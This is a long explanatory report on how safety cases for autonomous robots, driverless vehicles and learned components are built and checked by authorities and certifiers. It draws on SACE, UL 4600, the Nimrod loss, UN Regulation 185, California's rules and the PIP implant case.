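If the paving is too slippery, the braking report is still accurate but no longer supports its goal. For example, a robot that travels at 1.4 m/s and reacts in 0.3 s needs 1.40 m to stop on wet leaves that limit its deceleration to 1 m/s². Engineers can deal with this by measuring how slippery the paving is or allowing a longer stopping distance.

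The assumption that the hazard list is complete is much harder to deal with. If nobody listed mirrored shopfronts as a hazard, every smaller goal could be true and the robot could still drive into one and shatter it over a passer-by. A reader could not discover the omission from the test reports, because the maker chose the tests from the same list.

Adler and Klaes give a simpler example of such an assumption. An infrared camera can detect a worker only if the worker's body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. As with walking speed, a factory can enforce this restriction but a city cannot.

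### SACE, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York have written SACE, a method for building safety cases. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), requires developers to give a separate argument and evidence that their hazard list is complete. The method has eight stages, which developers repeat as the design changes.

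| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the robot does on its own, where it does it, and which scenarios it will meet | Record what shopfronts are made of, as well as where they are |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combine each scenario with a state of the surroundings and a decision by the robot | The robot follows its route, a child stands in the way, and the robot keeps its speed |
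| 3. Safe operating concept | Set requirements for the behaviour of the whole robot, with tighter limits after a failure | Drive at half speed if the long-range sensor fails |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide those requirements among the parts without losing their intent | Turn "stop before people" into a detection range and a braking distance |
| 5. Design | Justify the main design decisions, including backups and runtime monitors | Explain why two sensors will not fail together |
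| 6. Hazardous failures | Search the chosen design for new ways to cause harm | Low sun blinds this model of camera |
| 7. Operation out of context | Show that the robot notices when it leaves its domain and stays acceptably safe | The robot reaches a flooded street |
| 8. Verification | Test or prove that the robot meets the requirements, and justify why that evidence is enough | Braking tests and the reasons for choosing them |

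In the second stage, developers compare the robot's actual surroundings with the robot's model of them. This reveals hazards from both missed objects and false detections. For example, a car may hit a cyclist it fails to detect at a roundabout, or be hit from behind if it stops for a cyclist who isn't there.

Hawkins and colleagues ask for two validation reports as evidence about the operating context, one on the domain and one on the scenarios. Experienced people with different backgrounds should review the scenarios, perhaps using simulations so that they all picture the same events. Developers can also check the scenarios against records from systems already in operation. They have to justify the level of detail too, because an entry for "people" may omit a relevant difference between adults and children, while too many distinctions make the analysis unmanageable.

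The guidance is inconsistent about what this evidence can show. Its model argument includes the claim that developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant scenarios, yet Hawkins and colleagues write that nobody can list them all for an open environment such as an urban street. A developer who copies the model argument word for word would therefore claim something that Hawkins and colleagues consider impossible to establish. It would be more honest to state how thoroughly the developers searched for scenarios, as under ISO 21448.

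The seventh stage partly makes up for this, because developers must argue that the robot remains acceptably safe outside its domain. One example in the guidance is a car that meets a flash flood too suddenly to avoid it. The developers must show how the car recognises the flood, how quickly it does so, and what it does next. If they plan to hand control to a driver, they must consider that the driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily again.

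This helps with a burst water main but not with a mirrored shopfront on a dry, mapped pavement, where the robot is still inside its domain and so has no boundary crossing to detect. For such cases, Hawkins and colleagues rely on designs that can cope with the unexpected, for example by using different kinds of sensor.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues) first appeared in July 2022, and most of the changes in version 1.1 concern verification. In the original, developers described and justified their tests in a single log. Under version 1.1, they write a plan that sets out the tests and why they are sufficient, and keep a separate log of what the testers did, when, and what went wrong. They must also argue that the testing, including the people and tools involved, was trustworthy. Separating the plan from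 the log is useful because a reviewer with both documents can see whether somebody dropped a test after a bad result.

The rest of the guidance changed little. The first version said case studies would follow within months, but version 1.1 still describes them as planned. The method also stops at deployment, applies to one system at a time, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

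### Learned components and checklists

SACE ends once developers have assigned requirements to individual components. AMLAS, a companion method from York, covers components that use machine learning. Its six stages address the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the argument for the safety case. For the Model D's person detector, the developers would have to argue that the training images suit the two districts and include enough children, wheelchairs and dark coats. They would also have to test the detector on images they had not used to develop it.

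UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, works more like a checklist. Koopman, who led the drafting, and the standard's committee listed topics that a safety case should address, along with common mistakes, and graded the topics from mandatory to recommended. They did not prescribe a design or a passing score. A developer can leave out some topics but may have to explain why.

A checklist like this records hazards that other people did not expect. If an earlier robot hit a glass door, an entry on transparent and reflective surfaces could lead the Model D's maker to consider shopfronts, which it might miss if it started from a blank page. However, a company can fill in a checklist mechanically, and no committee can list a hazard that nobody has discovered yet.

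### Nimrod and the search for confirmation

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the executive summary of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and a refuelling modification, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

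The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the case were therefore documenting a conclusion they already held. The flying record was evidence only that such a fire was rare, because a design flaw can stay dormant for decades.

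In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) later summarised the faults, which included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He called the result "paper safety" and had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least remind authors to look for dangers.

Nimrod is one example of what a badly made safety case can miss, and it doesn't show how common bad ones are. But the temptation is widespread, because the company that writes the safety case usually wants to sell the product. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

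### No agreed way to calculate confidence

A certification body has to decide how much confidence to place in a safety case, and many researchers have proposed ways to calculate it. Analysts estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the estimates into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no published worked example, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

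One test used an imagined system with 21 hazards and good evidence for all of them. The technique scored the support for the claim that the system was safe at 0.80 out of 1. Replacing the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the hazard was still present lowered the score only to 0.77. Relabelling 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard then lowered it to 0.08, although the system and its behaviour had not changed. The score therefore depended more on how the hazards were grouped than on whether a known hazard remained.

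Another result, even more relevant to open environments, concerns a technique that includes the analyst's confidence that the hazard list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this from 99.9% to 0.1%, meaning near certainty that the list had gaps, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

These examples leave open the possibility that some calculations of confidence work, but Graydon and Holloway argue that the inventors have to show that their numbers are trustworthy, and that none had produced strong evidence of this. Practitioners seem to share the doubt. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, had concerns about quantitative ones, and mentioned extra work, poor guidance and subjective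 results as obstacles.

### Gaps that reviewers miss

Without a reliable formula, the decision depends on human judgement, which also varies. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which Cyra and Górski, who had developed one of the twelve techniques, divided 31 master's students into three groups. Each group assessed a different type of argument step on a five-point scale. Students sometimes rated the same conclusion twice, given the same ratings for its supporting statements. Their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step, so a student could easily rate an argument "high" one time and "very high" the next.

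The students' ratings differed from the formula's by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. This is limited support for the formula, because Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set its parameters. The experiment also measured consistency rather than accuracy, since nobody knew the correct ratings. Experienced assessors might do better than students.

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. Reviewers often have trouble finding the argument at all. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how they have to extract it from long documents, whose writers may assume that readers know the system as well as they do. A missing hazard is even harder to notice, because there is no incorrect statement to find.

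The same researchers asked four language models to review safety cases. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still have to do the review. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so current models would probably be more helpful.

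### Writing the doubts into the case

One remedy is to have the people who write a safety case record reasons for doubting parts of it, called defeaters. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, distinguishes doubts about whether a claim is true from doubts about the evidence. If a trial robot hits a shopfront, the collision contradicts the claim that it always stops in time. If all 3,000 encounters in the detection report took place in summer, the report may be weaker evidence than it seems. A reviewer can also doubt the reasoning, accepting every smaller claim but pointing out that together they don't establish the larger one.

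Goodenough treats confidence as the absence of doubt, so it grows as a safety case's writers eliminate the doubts they have identified. This approach rewards people for finding problems, which the Nimrod team had little reason to do. But eliminating every identified doubt means little if nobody looked hard for others.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt. The form records which claim the doubt affects, who raised it, when the problem could arise, how the company will monitor it and what risk remains. Language models can help fill in such forms. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated doubts about two industrial cases. One doubt about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider is that the argument relies entirely on one set of monitors to detect beam loss in time. A similar doubt about the Model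 D's camera would be worth recording.

Bloomfield and Rushby have built defeaters into a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. An assessor should consider how well the argument supports the claim, how the safety case writers investigated and answered objections, and which doubts remain. The aim is a justification so strong that no credible new information would overturn it. In an open environment the writers can't reach that standard for the hazard list, so they have to record its possible gaps as a remaining doubt and decide openly whether to accept the risk. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) also recommends keeping answered doubts in the safety case so that later reviewers can check the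 answers.

Assurance 2.0 favours steps in which the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. This also makes probabilities easier to handle, because the doubt about the larger claim cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the smaller ones. If the assessor has 1% doubt about each of ten smaller claims, the larger claim is at least 90% probable. But if one of the ten is that the hazard list is complete, and the assessor is only 0.1% confident of that, the doubts add up to more than 100% and the calculation gives no support to the larger claim.

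However, the doubts add up quickly. With a hundred smaller claims, each held with 99% confidence, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the overall claim is zero, even if the system is very safe. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that uses the way an argument breaks its claims down. With any such method, someone must still estimate the doubt about the hazard list, and that estimate will dominate the result for a robot on a public street.

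### Claims that operating data can overturn

A safety case can also state in advance which observations would prove it wrong. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. The Model D's maker claims the robot detects at least 99.9% of people by the time they are 2 m away. The matching indicator is the share of encounters in which the robot has not detected the person by that distance. If this share stays above 0.1%, the claim is false, even if the robot has not hit anyone.

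The assumption that the hazard list is complete can have an indicator too, such as how often the fleet meets a kind of event that is not on the list. The indicator misses events that nobody logs, as any operating record does, but it gives the maker an agreed point at which to stop relying on the assumption, which the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying did not provide.

A sound safety case for the Model D thus establishes that the robot is acceptably safe on these pavements if the paving allows enough braking, the people it meets resemble those in the tests, and the hazard list omits nothing serious. Engineers can measure the braking street by street and repeat the detection tests each season, but they cannot confirm that the hazard list is complete. A city official who reads the case can see how much the claim depends on it, and might allow ten robots at first instead of a thousand.

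## How authorities and certifiers check the claim

The maker of the Model D chose the evidence for its safety case, wrote the argument and wants to sell the robot. A city official therefore has more reason to believe the case if somebody competent and independent has looked for faults in it.

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 describe how authorities should check such cases for automated road vehicles. Their technical content is nearly the same, but they belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington, explains that Regulation 185 leads to type approvals that other participating countries recognise. GTR 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational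 design domain, even if a person must take over elsewhere. Neither applies to pavement robots, but assessors of those robots would face many of the same problems.

### Adopted, or nearly adopted

In June 2026 UN News described the new rules as adopted. This was correct for GTR 26, because the UN vehicle forum establishes global technical regulations by vote, but Regulation 185 still has to go through a treaty procedure.

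The parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months from the notice of 30 July 2026 to object to the regulation (United Nations, 2026). If no more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. No authority can grant an approval under the regulation before then. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it. Enough objections to block the regulation seem unlikely, since delegates from Japan, Norway, the European Union and the United Kingdom welcomed the text, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

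Members of the 1998 Agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting GTR 26, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it cannot adopt it must explain why in writing. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not turn it into federal regulations. China has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese delegate said the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions.

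### An application under Regulation 185

Suppose a company seeks approval for a driverless taxi that will operate in a rainy city at up to 50 km/h. The approval authority, or a technical service it designates, audits the company's safety management system, which is the set of processes the company uses to find, control and track safety risks over the taxi's life. An auditor might ask who can stop a launch, then follow one engineer's warning about braking on wet roads to see who received it and what they did. The audit can reveal that a company ignores warnings, but it provides no direct evidence that the taxi will detect a child in the rain.

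Some of the guidance for these audits may become less demanding under two July 2026 proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. One would delete the expectation that companies actively develop their staff's competence, and have the auditor check that training plans exist and are maintained. The other would replace a reference to "effective" communication channels with a check that channels exist. Auditors will agree more easily on whether a plan exists than on whether it works. But a company can have a good training plan without following it, and Haddon-Cave criticised audits of process alone after the Nimrod accident.

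The assessor also reviews the safety case, which must show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. The requirements are broad. One, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The rules set no numerical performance limits and require no particular technology. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different decisions about the same taxi without either misapplying Regulation 185. American vehicle standards, by contrast, must by law be specific and objective.

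The company tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and the assessor has to judge whether each test environment, including the simulator, is credible. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed guidance on what an assessor may do about gaps in the test results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor could name untested situations and ask for more evidence, vary the starting conditions, or have the company test what happens when the taxi leaves its domain.

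This is the best opportunity in the procedure to find a hazard that the company missed. For example, an assessor who has seen another company's car misjudge a mirrored shopfront can ask about them. However, under SAE's text, the variations should fit the limits of the company's test tools. If the simulator cannot render mirrored glass, the assessor has to know that and insist on a track test.

The authority then runs confirmatory tests. It selects scenarios that suit the taxi's functions, its domain and the claims in the safety case, and it may run them in simulation. A European Commission proposal, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow scenarios inside the domain, at its boundary or beyond it. Under another SAE proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the tests are meant to verify that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate, except for road tests that cannot be repeated precisely.

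A small number of repeated tests can easily miss errors. If 2% of the company's reported results are wrong and the assessor repeats 30 tests chosen at random, there is a 45% chance of finding at least one error. With 100 repeats, the chance is 87%. An assessor can improve on random selection by choosing the results that matter most to the argument. But even if every repeat matches, the company may have chosen the wrong tests.

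In the last step, the authority decides whether to grant the approval. A guidance document is meant to help authorities decide consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 version explains the requirements without adding any. Its drafters dealt with nearly 60 change requests in the summer and plan to have the document adopted in March 2027. If Regulation 185 enters into force in January, the first applicants and assessors will have to work from a draft.

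### The competent and careful driver

The approved system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who lower the average, but it does not specify how quickly a competent and careful driver reacts or how much they slow down.

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer has to explain how it defines and applies the benchmark, but no single approach is presumed to be better. The manufacturer may compare the system with a reference driver or with the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine several methods. It should also allow for national differences and select any data about human drivers appropriately.

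The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 m ahead of the taxi, which is travelling at 50 km/h. The company compares the taxi with a simulated human driver who starts at the same speed and brakes at 7 m/s².

| Simulated driver's reaction time | Result for the simulated driver |
|---|---|
| 0.75 s | Stops after 24.2 m, just before reaching the child |
| 1.0 s | Hits the child at 22 km/h |
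| 1.5 s | Hits the child at 42 km/h |

If the taxi hits the child at 15 km/h, it does worse than the first driver and better than the other two. All three drivers' reaction times could be defended as a competent person's.

The comparison also assumes that a careful driver would have been travelling at 50 km/h. If parked vans hid the pavement, such a driver might have slowed to 30 km/h, and would then stop after 17.5 m even with the slowest reaction in the table. A reference driver defined only by reaction times leaves out much of what makes a driver careful, so an assessor should also examine what happens before the emergency.

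Even with data from real drivers, nobody can calculate a crash rate for only those who are sober and attentive. A company still has to choose a group that resembles them, such as drivers of recent cars, and defend that choice.

This freedom is useful because an assessor may learn little about a city taxi from a test designed for a motorway truck. The disadvantage is that the applicant chooses its own comparator. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a similar objection to an earlier draft of the EU's rules for automated vehicles, because the draft let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. ETSC accepted that approval authorities would review the criteria but wanted regulators to set acceptable safety levels. Under Regulation 185, an authority could reduce the problem by asking the company to fix its comparator before seeing the test results.

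### Gaps that the drafters found

The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan the next phase of work. For that meeting, the United Kingdom submitted a comparison of Regulation 185's requirements with the section on how authorities assess them. The comparison showed requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and passages that could not be matched directly. The United Kingdom asked whether the assessment section should be kept as it is, aligned with the requirements, simplified or removed.

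When no assessment method is specified for a requirement, the company still has to meet it, but one authority may ask for a test while another accepts a paragraph in the safety case. The difference matters for type approval because other countries have to accept whichever method the first authority used.

Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Their decisions are hard to trace, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. However, such systems can respond flexibly to traffic, and they depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in a new city.

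A conventional system makes some of this easier. If the taxi hits a child, investigators can check whether the perception software detected the child, whether the prediction software expected the child to cross, and whether the planner chose to brake. The safety case can make a separate claim about each part. In an end-to-end system, there may be no internal signal that corresponds to "child detected", so an assessor has to rely more on tests of the whole taxi. Those tests are useful, but they give the assessor less reason to believe that a taxi that succeeds in one street will also succeed in the next.

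Japan suggested listing the problems and discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements before amending the text. It did not propose a specific test. The Netherlands later proposed that companies run an AI management system, which would cover data, model development, validation and monitoring without special tests for each product. That would give auditors a better record of how a company built its model, but it would not make individual driving decisions easier to explain.

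The drafters' list also includes what a system should do if expected remote support does not arrive, and whether one authority should accept another's audit of a safety management system. The next meeting is due to open in The Hague on 7 December, and its agenda includes end-to-end systems and the careful-driver assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its final drafts.

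### California reads a description

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. A car must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, which is too few to show that it matches human drivers, so most of the argument for its safety has to come from the safety case.

The *Final Statement of Reasons* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles explains that a company submits a comprehensive description of its safety case, including how the evidence supports it. The department decided against requiring all the evidence because it "may be highly technical and voluminous". It also prescribes no single safety standard, on the grounds that none covers the whole subject, and asks companies to identify the standards and methods they used.

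An official who reads only a description of a safety case can notice that an argument is missing, for example if the case never mentions floods. The official is much less likely to discover that a test report does not support the conclusion drawn from it, so a bad safety case can still appear sound.

The department can ask for specific information about incidents on public roads, and it receives regular operating data. It dropped a proposal to make manufacturers of heavy driverless trucks submit every route and local road they would use, after companies objected that the list would be hard to maintain. Instead, it restricts those trucks on slow local roads to direct routes between places such as depots and fuelling stations. In effect, California checks less before issuing a permit than Regulation 185 requires, and relies more on what it learns afterwards.

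### Learned components in machines and aircraft

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess "self-evolving" safety components. The manufacturer can have the body examine a representative machine, examine each machine individually, or approve and monitor the company's full quality system. Under the last option, the body assesses the company's processes more than the machine.

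The notified body will still need criteria for assessing the component. In 2022 Adler and Klaes found it hardly possible to show that learned software complied with the functional safety standards for machinery, because these were written for conventional programs. The standards list development measures for each integrity level but do not state how much each measure should reduce software faults, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for neural networks is as effective as the listed ones.

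Adler and Klaes also compared error rates. A safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level, may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while learned classifiers typically erred in between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases. Machinery standards stop at SIL 3, which allows ten times as many failures, and classifiers have improved since 2022. Even so, to accept a person detector at a high safety level, a notified body will usually need to rely on several sensors or a separate protective device rather than on one network's accuracy.

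The word "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. It clearly covers a network that continues to learn in a factory, but a manufacturer could argue that it excludes one trained before sale and then frozen, although both can miss the same crouching worker. For open environments, exempting the frozen network from outside assessment would be a mistake, because its performance limitations come from what it learned before sale.

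The Machinery Regulation overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but its requirement for a notified body does not depend on that law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For most of 2027, notified bodies will therefore assess learned safety components in machines while those duties are not yet in effect.

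Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. For conventional flight software, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and check that no code lacks a requirement. This tracing does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement such as "detect the runway".

EASA, the European aviation agency, proposed a replacement called learning assurance and developed it in a 2024 concept paper. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will work, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures how well the network performs on data not used in training. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee to develop a matching process standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE).

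This work starts with networks that stop learning before they enter service. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A runway detector that advises a pilot is easier to approve than one that lands the aircraft, because the pilot can reject a wrong answer. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do that, yet its regulators already allow learned perception. They can accept this partly because a taxi, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop.

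### Access, competence and payment

An assessor gets most of its information about a system from the company that built it. Under the UN rules, an authority may require demonstrations, audits or more tests, which give it more access than a written description does. But even the applicant may not have all the information. If a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier, the supplier may refuse to share its training data or source code.

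The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency have suggested approving the supplier's driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do for tyres and lamps. An authority could then examine the system directly without repeating the whole assessment for every car that uses it. They acknowledge that information could still be withheld and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A driving system is also much harder to separate from the car than a lamp, because a different camera position or longer braking distance can make the same software unsafe.

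Assessors have to understand learned perception, simulation, statistics and safety arguments, and know enough about the streets to notice a missing hazard. Few people have all of these skills. When Switzerland asked whether the provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval from another country, the British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. This avoids duplicated work, but it also means that one authority's mistake can affect countries that never examined the evidence.

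In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW granted provisional EU approval to Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", which still requires a driver to supervise it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC complained that a single national approval could become European policy "with no public deliberation". It also asked the European Commission for an open process in a 2026 letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. These objections show how hard it is for outsiders to judge an assessment when they cannot see the evidence, though they do not show that RDW's assessment was wrong.

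Companies usually pay for the assessment and can often choose the certifier. A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers, while one that approves a dangerous product damages its reputation and may face a lawsuit. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how likely anyone is to discover a bad assessment.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment on how payment affects pollution auditors' reports in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

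The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the safety of a robot on an unfamiliar street. But an authority could copy the arrangement by collecting fees centrally, assigning the assessor itself and having a second team recheck some cases. Moving the work to a public authority is not enough, because authorities can delegate checks back to the manufacturer, as the American aviation regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

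Certifiers and manufacturers also help to interpret the rules. In October 2026, a new UN workshop on applying Regulation 185 and GTR 26 confirmed the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers, as its joint secretaries. Their role is administrative, and the chairs come from the governments of Canada, France and Japan. The two associations have practical knowledge that the workshop needs, but passengers and pedestrians have no equivalent position.

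### What TÜV Rheinland did not have to inspect

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body under the EU's medical device rules, assessed PIP's quality system and the design of the implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and a French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

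TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP could therefore prepare, and the inspectors saw documents that described the approved product. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had examined PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown what silicone the company was buying.

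In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices themselves or inspect the manufacturer's business records. If evidence suggested that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies were there to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left national law to determine whether those people could claim damages from a body that negligently failed in its duties.

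National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. In 2020 the same court ruled in another PIP case that patients could in principle hold a notified body liable, and returned the case to a lower court. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

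The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. This directly addresses PIP's method, but a company that plans to cheat can still do so for most of the time between visits.

A robot maker could deceive an assessor in the same way, by submitting a good camera for assessment and fitting a cheaper one to the robots it sells. Unannounced visits and purchase records could reveal that, but they would not help with a mirrored shopfront, because the maker may have hidden nothing and built every robot exactly as approved. In that case, an injured pedestrian would have to show that a competent assessor should have asked about reflective glass. That would be easier to show if robots had already hit such shopfronts elsewhere and the assessor knew about it. After the first such accident, the assessor could reasonably answer that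 nobody had known to ask about reflective glass.

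## Reusing a certificate after a change

A robot that matches its certificate when it is sold may not match it a month later. The maker of the Model D sends out new software, a supplier stops making the camera, and a second city asks for the service. If a full assessment takes four months and new software comes every two weeks, repeating the assessment each time would leave the fleet eight versions behind, without the latest fixes for known dangers. But without any reassessment, the certificate would soon no longer match the robot in use. Someone therefore has to decide which of the old evidence still applies to the changed robot.

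### Four kinds of change

| Change | Blanks that alter | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software: a retrained person detector | Configuration | Braking and tilt tests; failure rate of the emergency stop | Detection tests, simulations, proofs about the network |
| New hardware: a heavier battery | Configuration | Detection tests, if the camera stays at the same height | Braking and tilt tests; fire safety |
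| New place or use: a second, hillier city | Conditions of use; sometimes the requirements and who judges | Failure rates of components; most track tests | Hazard list, mix of scenarios, tests on slopes |
| Certified part in a new system: the safety controller in a walking robot | Configuration, conditions of use and requirements | The controller's own failure rate | Everything about how the whole robot stops |

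The evidence and the date alter in every row, because somebody has to judge on a new date that the old results still apply.

The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. Rewriting the Model D's delivery messages may change thousands of lines of code without affecting safety. Retraining the person detector on a few hundred new photographs may change no code, but it can alter every weight in the network, and engineers cannot tell from the weights which people the detector will now miss.

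Moving a robot to a new area can invalidate a test result even if the robot itself is unchanged. Suppose its detector misses 0.05% of people in daylight and 1% at dusk. In a district where 5% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses just under 0.1% overall and meets its target of detecting 99.9%. In a city where 40% of encounters happen at dusk, the same detector misses 0.43%. The old test results are still useful because the maker recorded daylight and dusk separately and can reweight them for the new city.

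A certified part can fail in a new system while doing exactly what its designers specified. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight in 1996 because its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's higher sideways speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The software relied on a limit on sideways speed that was sound for Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against the new rocket's path. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, the developer of a part for an unknown vehicle (a "safety element out of context") writes down what the part assumes about the vehicle, and the buyer checks those assumptions.

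### Revision, extension or new approval

Vehicle law has the most detailed procedure for deciding what a change requires. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a manufacturer must tell the authority that granted a type approval about any change to the recorded details. No other authority can amend the approval. The authority then chooses between three outcomes:

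- **Revision:** the vehicle still complies and nobody needs to repeat a test, so the authority reissues the altered pages.
- **Extension:** somebody has to do further tests or inspections, information on the certificate itself has changed, or new rules now apply to the type. The authority issues an updated certificate with an extension number.
- **New approval:** an extension cannot cover the change, and the manufacturer has to apply again.

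For a driverless taxi, a different seat fabric might need only a revision, while a longer wheelbase might need an extension with new braking tests. Replacing separate perception and planning programs with a single end-to-end model might make it a new type. The boundary between an extension and a new type depends on what counts as the same type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, treats vehicles as one type if they do not differ in "essential aspects", such as the system's design and vehicle features that significantly influence its performance. The European Commission used almost the same definition for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Two authorities could easily disagree about whether a retrained network is an essential difference. The new UN Regulation No. 185 does not settle this either, since "system updates and thresholds" are on the list for the next phase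 of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

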